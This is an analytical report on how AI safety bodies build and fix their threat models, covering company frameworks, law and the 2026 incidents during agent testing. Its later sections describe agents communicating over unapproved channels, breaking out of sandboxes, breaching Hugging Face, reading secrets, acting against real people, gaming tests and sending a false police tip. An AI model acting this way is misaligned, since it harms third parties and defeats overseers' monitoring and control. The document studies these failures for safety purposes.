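Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies a decision maker who switches from her current model to a rival when the rival explains the data sufficiently better. Ba proves that a wrong model can survive against every possible rival, including the true one, only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that its user has some chance of settling into. The user must also start with a firm belief. If her initial belief is less firm, there is always some rival that would lead her to switch. In one application,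 very pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and never learn that they are wrong, while very optimistic ones trade and discover their error.

These results describe what a learner ends up believing after a very long time in an unchanging world, but the Fed had less than four years. They show that careful, unbiased learning can leave an institution with a false theory, but not how often this happens.

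### A testing body with four hazards on its list

Suppose a safety body tests 100 AI models for four listed hazards and 12 fail. A fifth, unlisted hazard is either absent from all models or present in 30 percent of them. If the fifth hazard does not affect the four tests, these results are equally likely in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Staff who began with odds of 19 to 1 against a fifth hazard should still hold those odds after testing all 100 models.

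The record can improve while the danger stays the same. If the developers fix the 12 failures, all 100 models will pass the next round, though 30 of them may still have the fifth hazard.

To learn about the fifth hazard, the body has to look beyond its standard tests. Suppose examiners take ten models at random and look for anything dangerous, without a list. If the fifth hazard exists, each model has it with a probability of 0.3, and the examiners notice it half the time, so they find it in any one model with a probability of 0.15. The probability that they miss it in all ten is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.197. If they find nothing, the odds that there is no such hazard rise from 19 to 1 to about 96 to 1. A single confirmed case would show that the hazard exists. The staff therefore learn more about the fifth hazard from ten open-ended examinations than from any number of standard tests.

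Sometimes evidence against a theory already exists, but nobody looks at it. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) gives the example of a patient who thinks she rarely recovers quickly from a cold without medicine. She tracks her recovery only when she takes it, so she never notices that she gets better just as fast without it. The paper also cites a study of Indonesian seaweed farmers who ignored the size of the pods they planted, although their own harvests could have shown them that size mattered. The Fed of the early 1930s resembles these cases more than a pure self-confirming equilibrium, because the Board never compared the two sides of Mississippi.

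Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues find that people tend to keep errors of omission longer than errors of needless detail. If the testing body had put an imaginary hazard on its list, years of tests that found nothing would eventually raise doubts, but a hazard missing from the list is never tested for, so there are no results to reveal the mistake. This is also why a newcomer can be useful. Someone who is unsure what matters will look at data that the experienced staff have stopped checking.

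### Bias, groupthink and paradigms

A wrong theory can gain support without confirmation bias, the habit of seeking out or overrating evidence for what one already believes. The official with odds of 9 to 1, for example, did not overrate any evidence. One way to check for bias is to give the same record to a careful outsider who starts with the same odds as the staff. If she reaches a different conclusion, the staff have probably misread the evidence. If she agrees with them, the problem is in the record, and warning the staff about bias will not help.

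People who notice different parts of the same event can draw opposite conclusions from it. *Ideological Bayesians*, an essay on how rational people come to disagree, gives the example of a remark that is both insightful and aggressive. The speaker's fans are more likely to notice the insight, and his critics the aggression. Each side updates correctly on what it noticed, and their opinions of him move further apart.

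In groupthink, members of a close group hide their doubts for the sake of agreement. A self-confirming equilibrium can occur without a group or hidden doubts. Harrison and his opponents argued openly in 1930. Open debate can bring out evidence that some member already has, but not the results of a policy that nobody has tried.

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the shared framework within which scientists normally work. When an experiment goes wrong, they tend to doubt the experimenter's skill before the framework. Scientists in Kuhn's account still see the anomalies, and may eventually see so many that they change frameworks, whereas an institution in a self-confirming equilibrium sees none. The instructor with the wrong model of praise is closer to Kuhn's scientists, since her records contain evidence against her theory. An institution may have several of these problems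 at once, and a biased or conformist staff is less likely to try the action that would reveal the error.

### When persistence becomes lock-in

Good scientists often keep theories that have failed a test, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought they were right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes two of his main examples. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, but they kept the theory until Einstein offered a better one. Copernicus's theory that the earth moves around the sun implied that the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly during the year, but nobody could detect this shift until 1838, almost three centuries after he published the theory. Astronomers who rejected the theory because they saw no shift would have been wrong about the earth's motion. By this standard, a central bank that dropped its theory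 after one bad year, or a safety body that rewrote its threat model after every surprise, would be foolish.

Lakatos defended stubbornness only in some cases. In his account, scientists protect a hard core of central claims and adjust the assumptions around it. A research program is progressive if these adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true. It is degenerating if they only explain away failures.

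In terms of Bayes' rule, explaining away a result means changing its probability after the result is known. Suppose sustained purchases bring recovery, and an official who had given this a probability of 0.1 now says that the excess had run its course and recovery was due anyway. He has raised the probability to about 0.7, which returns the likelihood ratio to 1 and leaves his odds at 9 to 1. He would have done better to defend the theory with a new prediction, for instance that the banks Atlanta had rescued would soon fail. That defense would have been fair, even though events would have proved the prediction wrong.

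Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating research program, because such a program can recover. This patience suits astronomy better than public safety. Astronomers' beliefs didn't affect how the stars moved, telescopes kept improving, and nobody lost their savings while the question remained open. The Fed's belief determined which policies it tried, and so what it could learn, and depositors lost money during the delay.

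Persistence becomes lock-in when an institution, acting as it does now, is unlikely to find evidence that its theory is false, or would explain that evidence away. An official can be 90 percent sure of the excess theory without being locked in, provided he supports sustained purchases in this slump and the next and does not afterwards change the odds he gave of a recovery. If the theory is wrong, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one of the two programs will bring a recovery that counts against it. A colleague who is only 60 percent sure but always votes against purchases may never learn that the theory is wrong.

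A safety body cannot test its theory by releasing a harmful system, but it may still learn from small trials, from institutions that acted differently, or from examiners who look for problems without a checklist. If it can do none of these, it should not become more confident in its theory, however many years pass without an incident.

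## What AI safety bodies take the danger to be, and how that view becomes fixed

Companies and governments have published many of the hazard lists that AI safety staff work from. The lists resemble one another, partly because they derive from a framework that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in September 2023. It was the first company framework for catastrophic AI risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research center GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and these frameworks helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

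Most of the frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of ability in a named area, such as helping to make a biological weapon, at which a company or a law requires stronger safeguards.

### Thresholds at three companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design new weapons at least as destructive as COVID-19.

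Another threshold covers misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. It applies once a system has enough access, independence and skill at deception to plausibly commit sabotage and make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to become possible first inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of its successors or tamper with evidence about their safety.

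The remaining threshold is for automated AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold (3 × 3). At double the pace, two such years of progress would fit into one, and effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

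Anthropic's staff test what the models can do, examine how they tend to behave and monitor their use inside the company. They publish the results in a Risk Report every three to six months. Crossing a threshold used to place stricter requirements on the company. Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are safe at each threshold, but Anthropic commits itself to that standard only in certain cases, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model. It reasons that if one careful company stopped alone, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances.

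Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a joint category for automated AI research and misalignment. For each, staff identify the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. They test a new leading model before its first release outside the company and use lower alert levels to notice when it is approaching a threshold.

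A model that reaches one of these critical levels needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse, Google DeepMind requires the safety case only before external release. For automated research and misalignment, it also requires one before high-risk uses inside the company. Staff do not need a safety case to continue developing the model in either case.

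OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response and kept planning to release the model.

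### The government institutes and the EU code

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies a wider range of harms than any of the three companies sets thresholds for. Its 2025 research agenda covers cyberattacks, dangerous chemistry and biology, crime, autonomous systems, AI's influence on people, and society's resilience. AISI also works on alignment and on ways to control models that may be misaligned. Much of its testing happens shortly before release, but *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that it published guidance that October on gaps that appear while developers are still training and evaluating a model. AISI is not a regulator, so its results do not oblige any company to act.

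The American center, renamed from CAISI to CAISSI in 2026, focuses more narrowly on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control and manipulation are not among its examples. The list is open-ended, so staff may study them anyway, but the word "demonstrable" favors dangers that someone can already show in a test.

The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to meet duties under the EU AI Act. The code names four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Signatories must also look for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society.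 They set their own measurable risk levels, assess models throughout development, and may go on developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

| Hazard | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Named risk |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Named risk |
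| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Exploratory threshold | Dropped in 2025 | Named risk |
| Misaligned systems | Threshold | Lower "tracked" level | Safeguards, but no category of its own | Named risk (loss of control) |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Possible source of risk |

A gap in the table does not mean that a company ignores the harm. Anthropic, for example, has a separate usage policy and a research program on AI's effects on society.

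### Harms added and dropped since 2025

The UK institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. That June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security". Both governments explained the changes by their priorities and offered no new evidence that the harms they set aside were small.

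OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had begun requiring tracked risks to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo, and it decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and watch for violations after release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger TheZvi found this unconvincing. The earlier framework's highest level for persuasion had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. He agreed that society would have to deal with much of the problem, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

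Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, though it still calls the category exploratory. AISI has tested persuasion directly. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to 19 language models about political issues. Training a model to persuade, or telling it how to, increased its effect on people's views far more than tailoring its messages to the individual did. The same methods also tended to make its claims less accurate. Persuasion can therefore be measured, at least over a short conversation, but the experiments could not show whether it would cause severe harm.

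Manipulation has also returned to OpenAI's documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the framework explains how the company meets legal requirements, including California's law and the EU code. The company still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Manipulation probably came back because the EU code names it as a risk.

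Companies have given misalignment more attention. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the 2025 version's coverage of misaligned models used inside the company but considers the planned safeguards inadequate. Anthropic formerly required staff to make a full case about misalignment only after a model crossed a threshold for automated research. Anthropic's change log (2026) records that in February 2026 the company decided Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But the decision had become harder and more subjective, so staff wrote a report on sabotage risk anyway. Later that month Anthropic gave misalignment its own threshold. The company's earlier weapons thresholds also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, which the current ones do not name.

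### Rival accounts of the danger

The frameworks mainly examine individual models, and not everyone who worries about AI thinks the danger lies there.

On the misuse account, AI is dangerous because it gives new skills to people who already want to do harm. If so, serious incidents will involve someone with a motive and will become more common as more people gain access to capable models. Refusals, identity checks and better protection against model theft should make such incidents less common. If misuse were the whole danger, a powerful model used only by trustworthy staff would be nearly harmless.

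Others fear losing control of the systems themselves. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warns that developers may accidentally build systems that pursue undesirable goals, and that such systems could win people's trust, gain resources and resist attempts to stop them. On this view, harm would occur that no user asked for, and it could happen inside the developer's own company. Capable models would also sometimes behave better when they recognize a test, so good results would become less informative as models improve.

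*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence even if no one uses AI maliciously and every AI system does what its owner wants. In its account, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests, and people have less power to make them. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies could ignore its citizens more safely than one that taxes their wages.

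Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations have to change before they can make much use of a new tool. They take accidents, inequality, damage to the press and concentrated power seriously, but consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. In their view, safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would put more effort into defenses such as email filters. They predict that the way people work will change much more slowly than what models can do, and that restricting powerful AI to a few companies will make society more fragile. Their account is consistent with rapid gains in test scores, but it would be contradicted if organizations quickly handed safety-critical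 work over to AI.

A fifth account concerns the institutions that find and correct mistakes. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argue that AI weakens courts, universities and the press by eroding expertise, cutting decision-making short and isolating people from one another. On this account, AI can do this damage without being hostile or gaining a dangerous new ability, and errors of every kind will last longer, including those unrelated to AI.

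If a new model passes all its tests, someone who worries mainly about misuse can be reassured, but someone worried about loss of control first has to ask whether the model recognized the tests. The result provides very little evidence for or against the accounts of Kulveit and colleagues or of Hartzog and Silbey, because the model would be about as likely to pass whether they were right or wrong. Testing those accounts would take other evidence, such as figures on how much governments depend on workers' taxes or how long scientific journals take to correct a false result. None of the three companies has a threshold based on such figures.

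### From company policy to law

A threat model becomes harder to change once it is part of a law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, an AI system must help with certain weapons, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. Companies then hire staff and write reports based on this definition. The definition excludes a slow loss of human influence, however serious, because that would not happen in a single incident.

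Some laws also use the computing power spent on training to decide which models to cover. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Engineers estimate this number with the formula

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and falls just below the line. With 120 billion parameters it takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵ and falls above it.

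The number is easy to check before anyone has tested the model, but the level of capability it corresponds to changes over time. If the efficiency of algorithms triples each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, then after two years a developer can match a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, which is far below the threshold. The threshold also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers questions, although giving a model more time to work can make it more capable.

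Legislators foresaw some of this. The European Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model below it on other grounds. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027. The return of manipulation to OpenAI's documents suggests that the law can also widen a company's view of the danger. Anthropic keeps its own definition of catastrophic risk separate from California's and handles legal duties in other documents, so it can change its threat model without waiting for the legislature.

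### Tests that decide what counts as evidence

Under Google DeepMind's rules, a model that reaches none of the listed levels counts as an acceptable risk because it should lack the abilities needed for serious harm. This is reasonable if staff have found all the important routes to harm. If they have missed one, a model can pass every test and still be dangerous, as in the example of the testing body with four hazards on its list. Google DeepMind does say it keeps looking for other areas of risk.

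Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers eight routes by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research, hiding flaws in computer code or copying itself outside the company. One of its formal claims is that "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that routes not on the list add little risk. Tests designed around the eight routes can't establish this, so the claim depends mostly on how hard staff have searched for others. Stating the claim in writing at least lets outsiders challenge it. The report also acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden abilities, or recognize tests more often, than staff believe.

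Ease of measurement can also influence what staff study. OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be measurable. In principle, Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons, but the company tests only AI research for now, partly because that is "more tractable to assess". Both choices are sensible when staff have limited time. But a danger nobody knows how to measure may stay off the list of tracked risks, and few people will then try to measure it.

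Shared software could spread the same choices. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests, and say they would like it to become the industry standard. Inspect can run many kinds of test, so it does not commit its users to a threat model. The risk would be greater if users also copied one another's tests and took matching results as independent confirmation.

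Staff can also notice when a test stops being useful. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that models now score so high on the company's best tests of automated research that the results no longer help show they are below the threshold. Anthropic kept its estimate of that risk at "low", but with less confidence. It raised its estimate for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and revised its earlier view of the less advanced weapons risk after finding a gap in its filters that had lasted eleven months. Its decision to publish these changes suggests that it does not collect only reassuring results.

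### Who does the work, and on whose terms

Few people know how to test advanced AI, and many of them have worked together. AISI advertises that its senior staff include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have formed a single community with its own ways of producing knowledge. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority.

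The paper examines web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Through these, newcomers learn which problems matter and start working on them. They publish for readers who share their assumptions, then take jobs in companies, universities and government. If the community hires people who care about the same problems, each new group of staff will tend to find the existing threat model natural. People who think that model is mistaken may never apply, or may look unqualified because they have not worked on the standard problems.

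This shows how a community could keep a mistaken view, but not that the view is mistaken or that anyone ignored evidence against it. Physicists also train one another and share assumptions. Many members of this community disagree sharply about how likely a catastrophe is and what would cause it. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, had earlier led a team at Anthropic that evaluated alignment.

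AISI depends on companies' goodwill to see new models, so it has a reason to avoid tests or publications that would make them less willing to give it access. Over several years, staff might come to see the tests that companies allow as the ones that matter. No published evidence shows that AISI has softened a finding for this reason. It has reported dozens of vulnerabilities, and its 17-day loss of access in 2026 came from a White House request, not from a company objecting to its work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to rely less on early access and do more research in neglected areas, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do.

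Governments can change an institute's view of the danger faster than any of these pressures can, as both renamings showed. An institute with a new mission needs different staff and tests, and may soon have little evidence about the harms it used to study. A later government could see that lack of evidence as a reason to leave those harms out of the mission. But ministers can reverse the change as quickly as they made it, so the mission alone does not make an institute's view permanent.

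### How often the frameworks change, and why

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind has published four since May 2024. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the source for the DeepMind count, welcomes the latest version but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 explain how the company will update them, but only eight set out conditions for halting development. The Federal Reserve of the early 1930s revised its theory much less readily than these companies revise their policies.

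However, a company that often revises its rules is not necessarily learning, because it may revise them for many reasons. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. The large change of February 2026 came mainly from an argument about competitors, not from a discovery about how AI causes harm. Other revisions did concern the danger itself. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to more closely fit the threat it had in mind.

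*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, explains that its author had been pushing for the change for about a year and that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The written rules had therefore continued to direct staff time after a senior insider came to doubt them, but that insider eventually got them changed.

Outsiders have also challenged Anthropic's reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that the company's February Risk Report overlooks how much AI could speed up research before it automates research completely. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review. The Fed's opponents of expansion never sought this kind of correction from the quantity theorists. But METR and Anthropic already agree that automated research is dangerous,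 and disagree about how the danger would develop. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have significant experience of testing for dangerous abilities. That experience makes them good at finding such mistakes, but requiring it may exclude people who think the company is testing for the wrong things.

Companies have kept changing their approach since the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* explains that the company now wants written safety arguments before it continues training its most advanced models. OpenAI has also let four outside research groups assess its work from inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic began to treat the speed of AI research as a separate policy question, alongside the safeguards for each model.

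These documents show several ways a body's view of the danger could become fixed, along with revisions and disagreements that make this less likely. They do not show that this has happened at any of the bodies.

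## The assumption that danger begins at release, tested by the incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, AI companies and safety institutions based much of their work on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous mainly when its developer releases it. If that is true, testing a model before release is the main safeguard, and the testing itself is safe. Two incidents in July 2026 happened during tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work toward a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, agents that the UK's AISI was testing acted against real people and organizations. In both cases, the agents did this without a customer or criminal asking them to.

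### What companies and institutes had assumed

OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (February 2025) reports that the company measured risks before and after adding safeguards, to verify that the risks were acceptable "prior to any model release". AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* set out an early plan to assess new models before and after deployment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute's work still centers on seeing the most advanced models before their developers deploy them.

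Companies' written policies did account for some danger before release. METR's comparison of these policies lists tests during training. Anthropic expected sabotage to become possible inside AI companies first, and OpenAI's "Critical" level required safeguards during development.

But OpenAI's rule applied the stricter safeguards only after testing had shown that a model was at the Critical level, so a dangerous test could take place without them. In July 2026 OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the Hugging Face breach as a sign that the company's models had reached that level.

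The belief that testing is safe showed more in how staff set up their tests than in policies. AISI switched off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, and gave agents access to the open internet. Both choices had been common practice among evaluators, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). OpenAI also ran internal cyber tests without the safeguards it uses on its public products. Evaluators had a good reason to remove these protections, because a filter that stops a model from attacking a computer also hides how well the model could attack without it. But the method is safe only if a model with fewer safeguards cannot do serious harm from inside a test.

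### METR's objection

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* challenged the comparison between AI and ordinary products. Crash-testing cars before they go on sale makes sense because most of the risk falls on the people who will use them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals its developers did not intend, perhaps even during training. A test just before release comes too late for harms during internal use and does little to prevent theft.

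METR added that training a model is harder to undo than releasing or using it. A company can withdraw a model from its customers, but as long as the model's files exist, someone can steal them.

METR wanted companies to forecast what future models could do, test models before many employees used them, improve security and internal monitoring, and tell the public more about unreleased models. It still considered testing before release probably necessary, and said its own past work was among the efforts that had focused on such testing.

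This account was closer to what happened in 2026 than the assumption it criticized, but it did not list testing as a source of danger. Companies that followed METR's advice to test earlier might have run more tests like those that went wrong, although the monitoring METR recommended could have caught the problem sooner.

METR later began to measure the danger from unreleased models directly. In a podcast episode recorded on May 15, 2026, Wiblin (2026) said that a tester had spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining what a malicious version of Claude could get away with there. OpenAI staff saw the first signs of trouble in their own tests about two weeks after the recording.

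### The warning signs at OpenAI

The chronology comes mainly from a report OpenAI published in August, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using an unapproved channel to communicate and reaching the internet without permission | Testing went on |
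| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity by agents | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 8–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19–20 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | Staff found that OpenAI's own agents were responsible |
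| July 21 | | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only OpenAI's staff could use, and the research model carried out most of the attack. Outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Forlini, they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the unapproved channel and that 700 of them joined the attack.

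The agents were trying to do well on a cybersecurity test, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. The hardest 22 percent of tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings when the proper tools did not work.

Staff therefore had evidence of the behavior about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. They may have taken it for reward hacking, the familiar problem of a model earning its reward in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI describes fighting reward hacking as a "constant effort" and says it has fixed most cases. Engineers who see a model cheat every week may come to think that cheating spoils a score and needs a patch but has no consequences outside the company.

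How staff respond to an alert depends on how much damage they think an escape could do. Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping a test unnecessarily wastes $1 million of computing time. If an escaped agent could do $100 million of damage, stopping is worthwhile as soon as the chance of a real escape is above 1 percent. If the worst outcome is a spoiled test worth $500,000, stopping is never worthwhile, even when the escape is certain. Two careful people with different threat models could therefore respond differently to the same alert.

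The blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that OpenAI's summary says some early warning signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the full report says they "could have". Only the first wording is an admission that staff fell short of a standard. The post also calls it baffling that anyone could see models communicating in secret or reaching the internet and let the matter go.

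OpenAI normally checks the reasoning that its public models write out as they work, but it had not extended these checks to the tests involved here. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports the company's view that such checks would probably have flagged the agents' behavior and allowed staff to step in sooner.

### AISI's tests in late July

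AISI began the tests that went wrong on July 25, four days after OpenAI had accepted responsibility for the breach. AISI also had warnings from its own research. In March it had introduced a benchmark to test whether agents could break out of a sandbox, the closed-off computer environment in which testers run them. In April it described an agent that had worked out, from inside a sandbox, which organization was testing it. On July 21 it reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

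In the July tests, agents had to break into simulated computer networks and find a hidden piece of data. They could use the internet to download tools. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often such behavior would occur elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents used things that an earlier one had left behind.

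AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert. The activity had by then continued intermittently for up to three days. Staff found it through general security monitoring because AISI had no system to watch these tests as they ran. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but several attempts failed because people outside the institute were careful, and AISI acknowledges that the margin was sometimes narrow.

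The institute also traced its decision to allow open internet access to a judgment about earlier models. Staff had considered the risk acceptable with those models, but "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The judgment may have been right when they made it. New facts about the old models could not have corrected it, because the problem was that later models were more capable.

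AISI interprets the agents' behavior cautiously because it had not told them to stay away from real people, and errors in the instructions made some tasks look impossible by legitimate means. It also can't yet say when an agent understood that its targets were real. But in some runs, agents exceeded their limits even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly, so faulty instructions don't fully explain their behavior.

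### Incidents at other testers, and Anthropic's October report

On July 29, Irregular, a private testing company, told OpenAI about another incident. According to OpenAI (2026), the testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The fictional target in one test had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

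Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* singles out an evaluation of whether a model could help a malicious employee gain access to a company's data. Irregular and its partners had identified this as an important real-world danger. They had thought carefully about who might misuse a model after its release, and the incidents arose while they were measuring that risk.

Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity tests. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that a test environment was misconfigured there too, and that Anthropic concluded it needed several independent controls rather than one barrier. When it resumed testing, it gave models explicit limits, checked that sandboxes were isolated, and added systems that can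 end a test before an unauthorized action takes place.

On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

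In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 is a small model that was already on public sale, so the case had little to do with whether Anthropic had released it and more to do with what it could access and whether anyone was monitoring it.

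The report also matters because it describes agents exceeding their limits in ordinary internal use. The problem therefore can't be treated as a hazard only of cyber tests with the filters off.

### What changed, and how quickly

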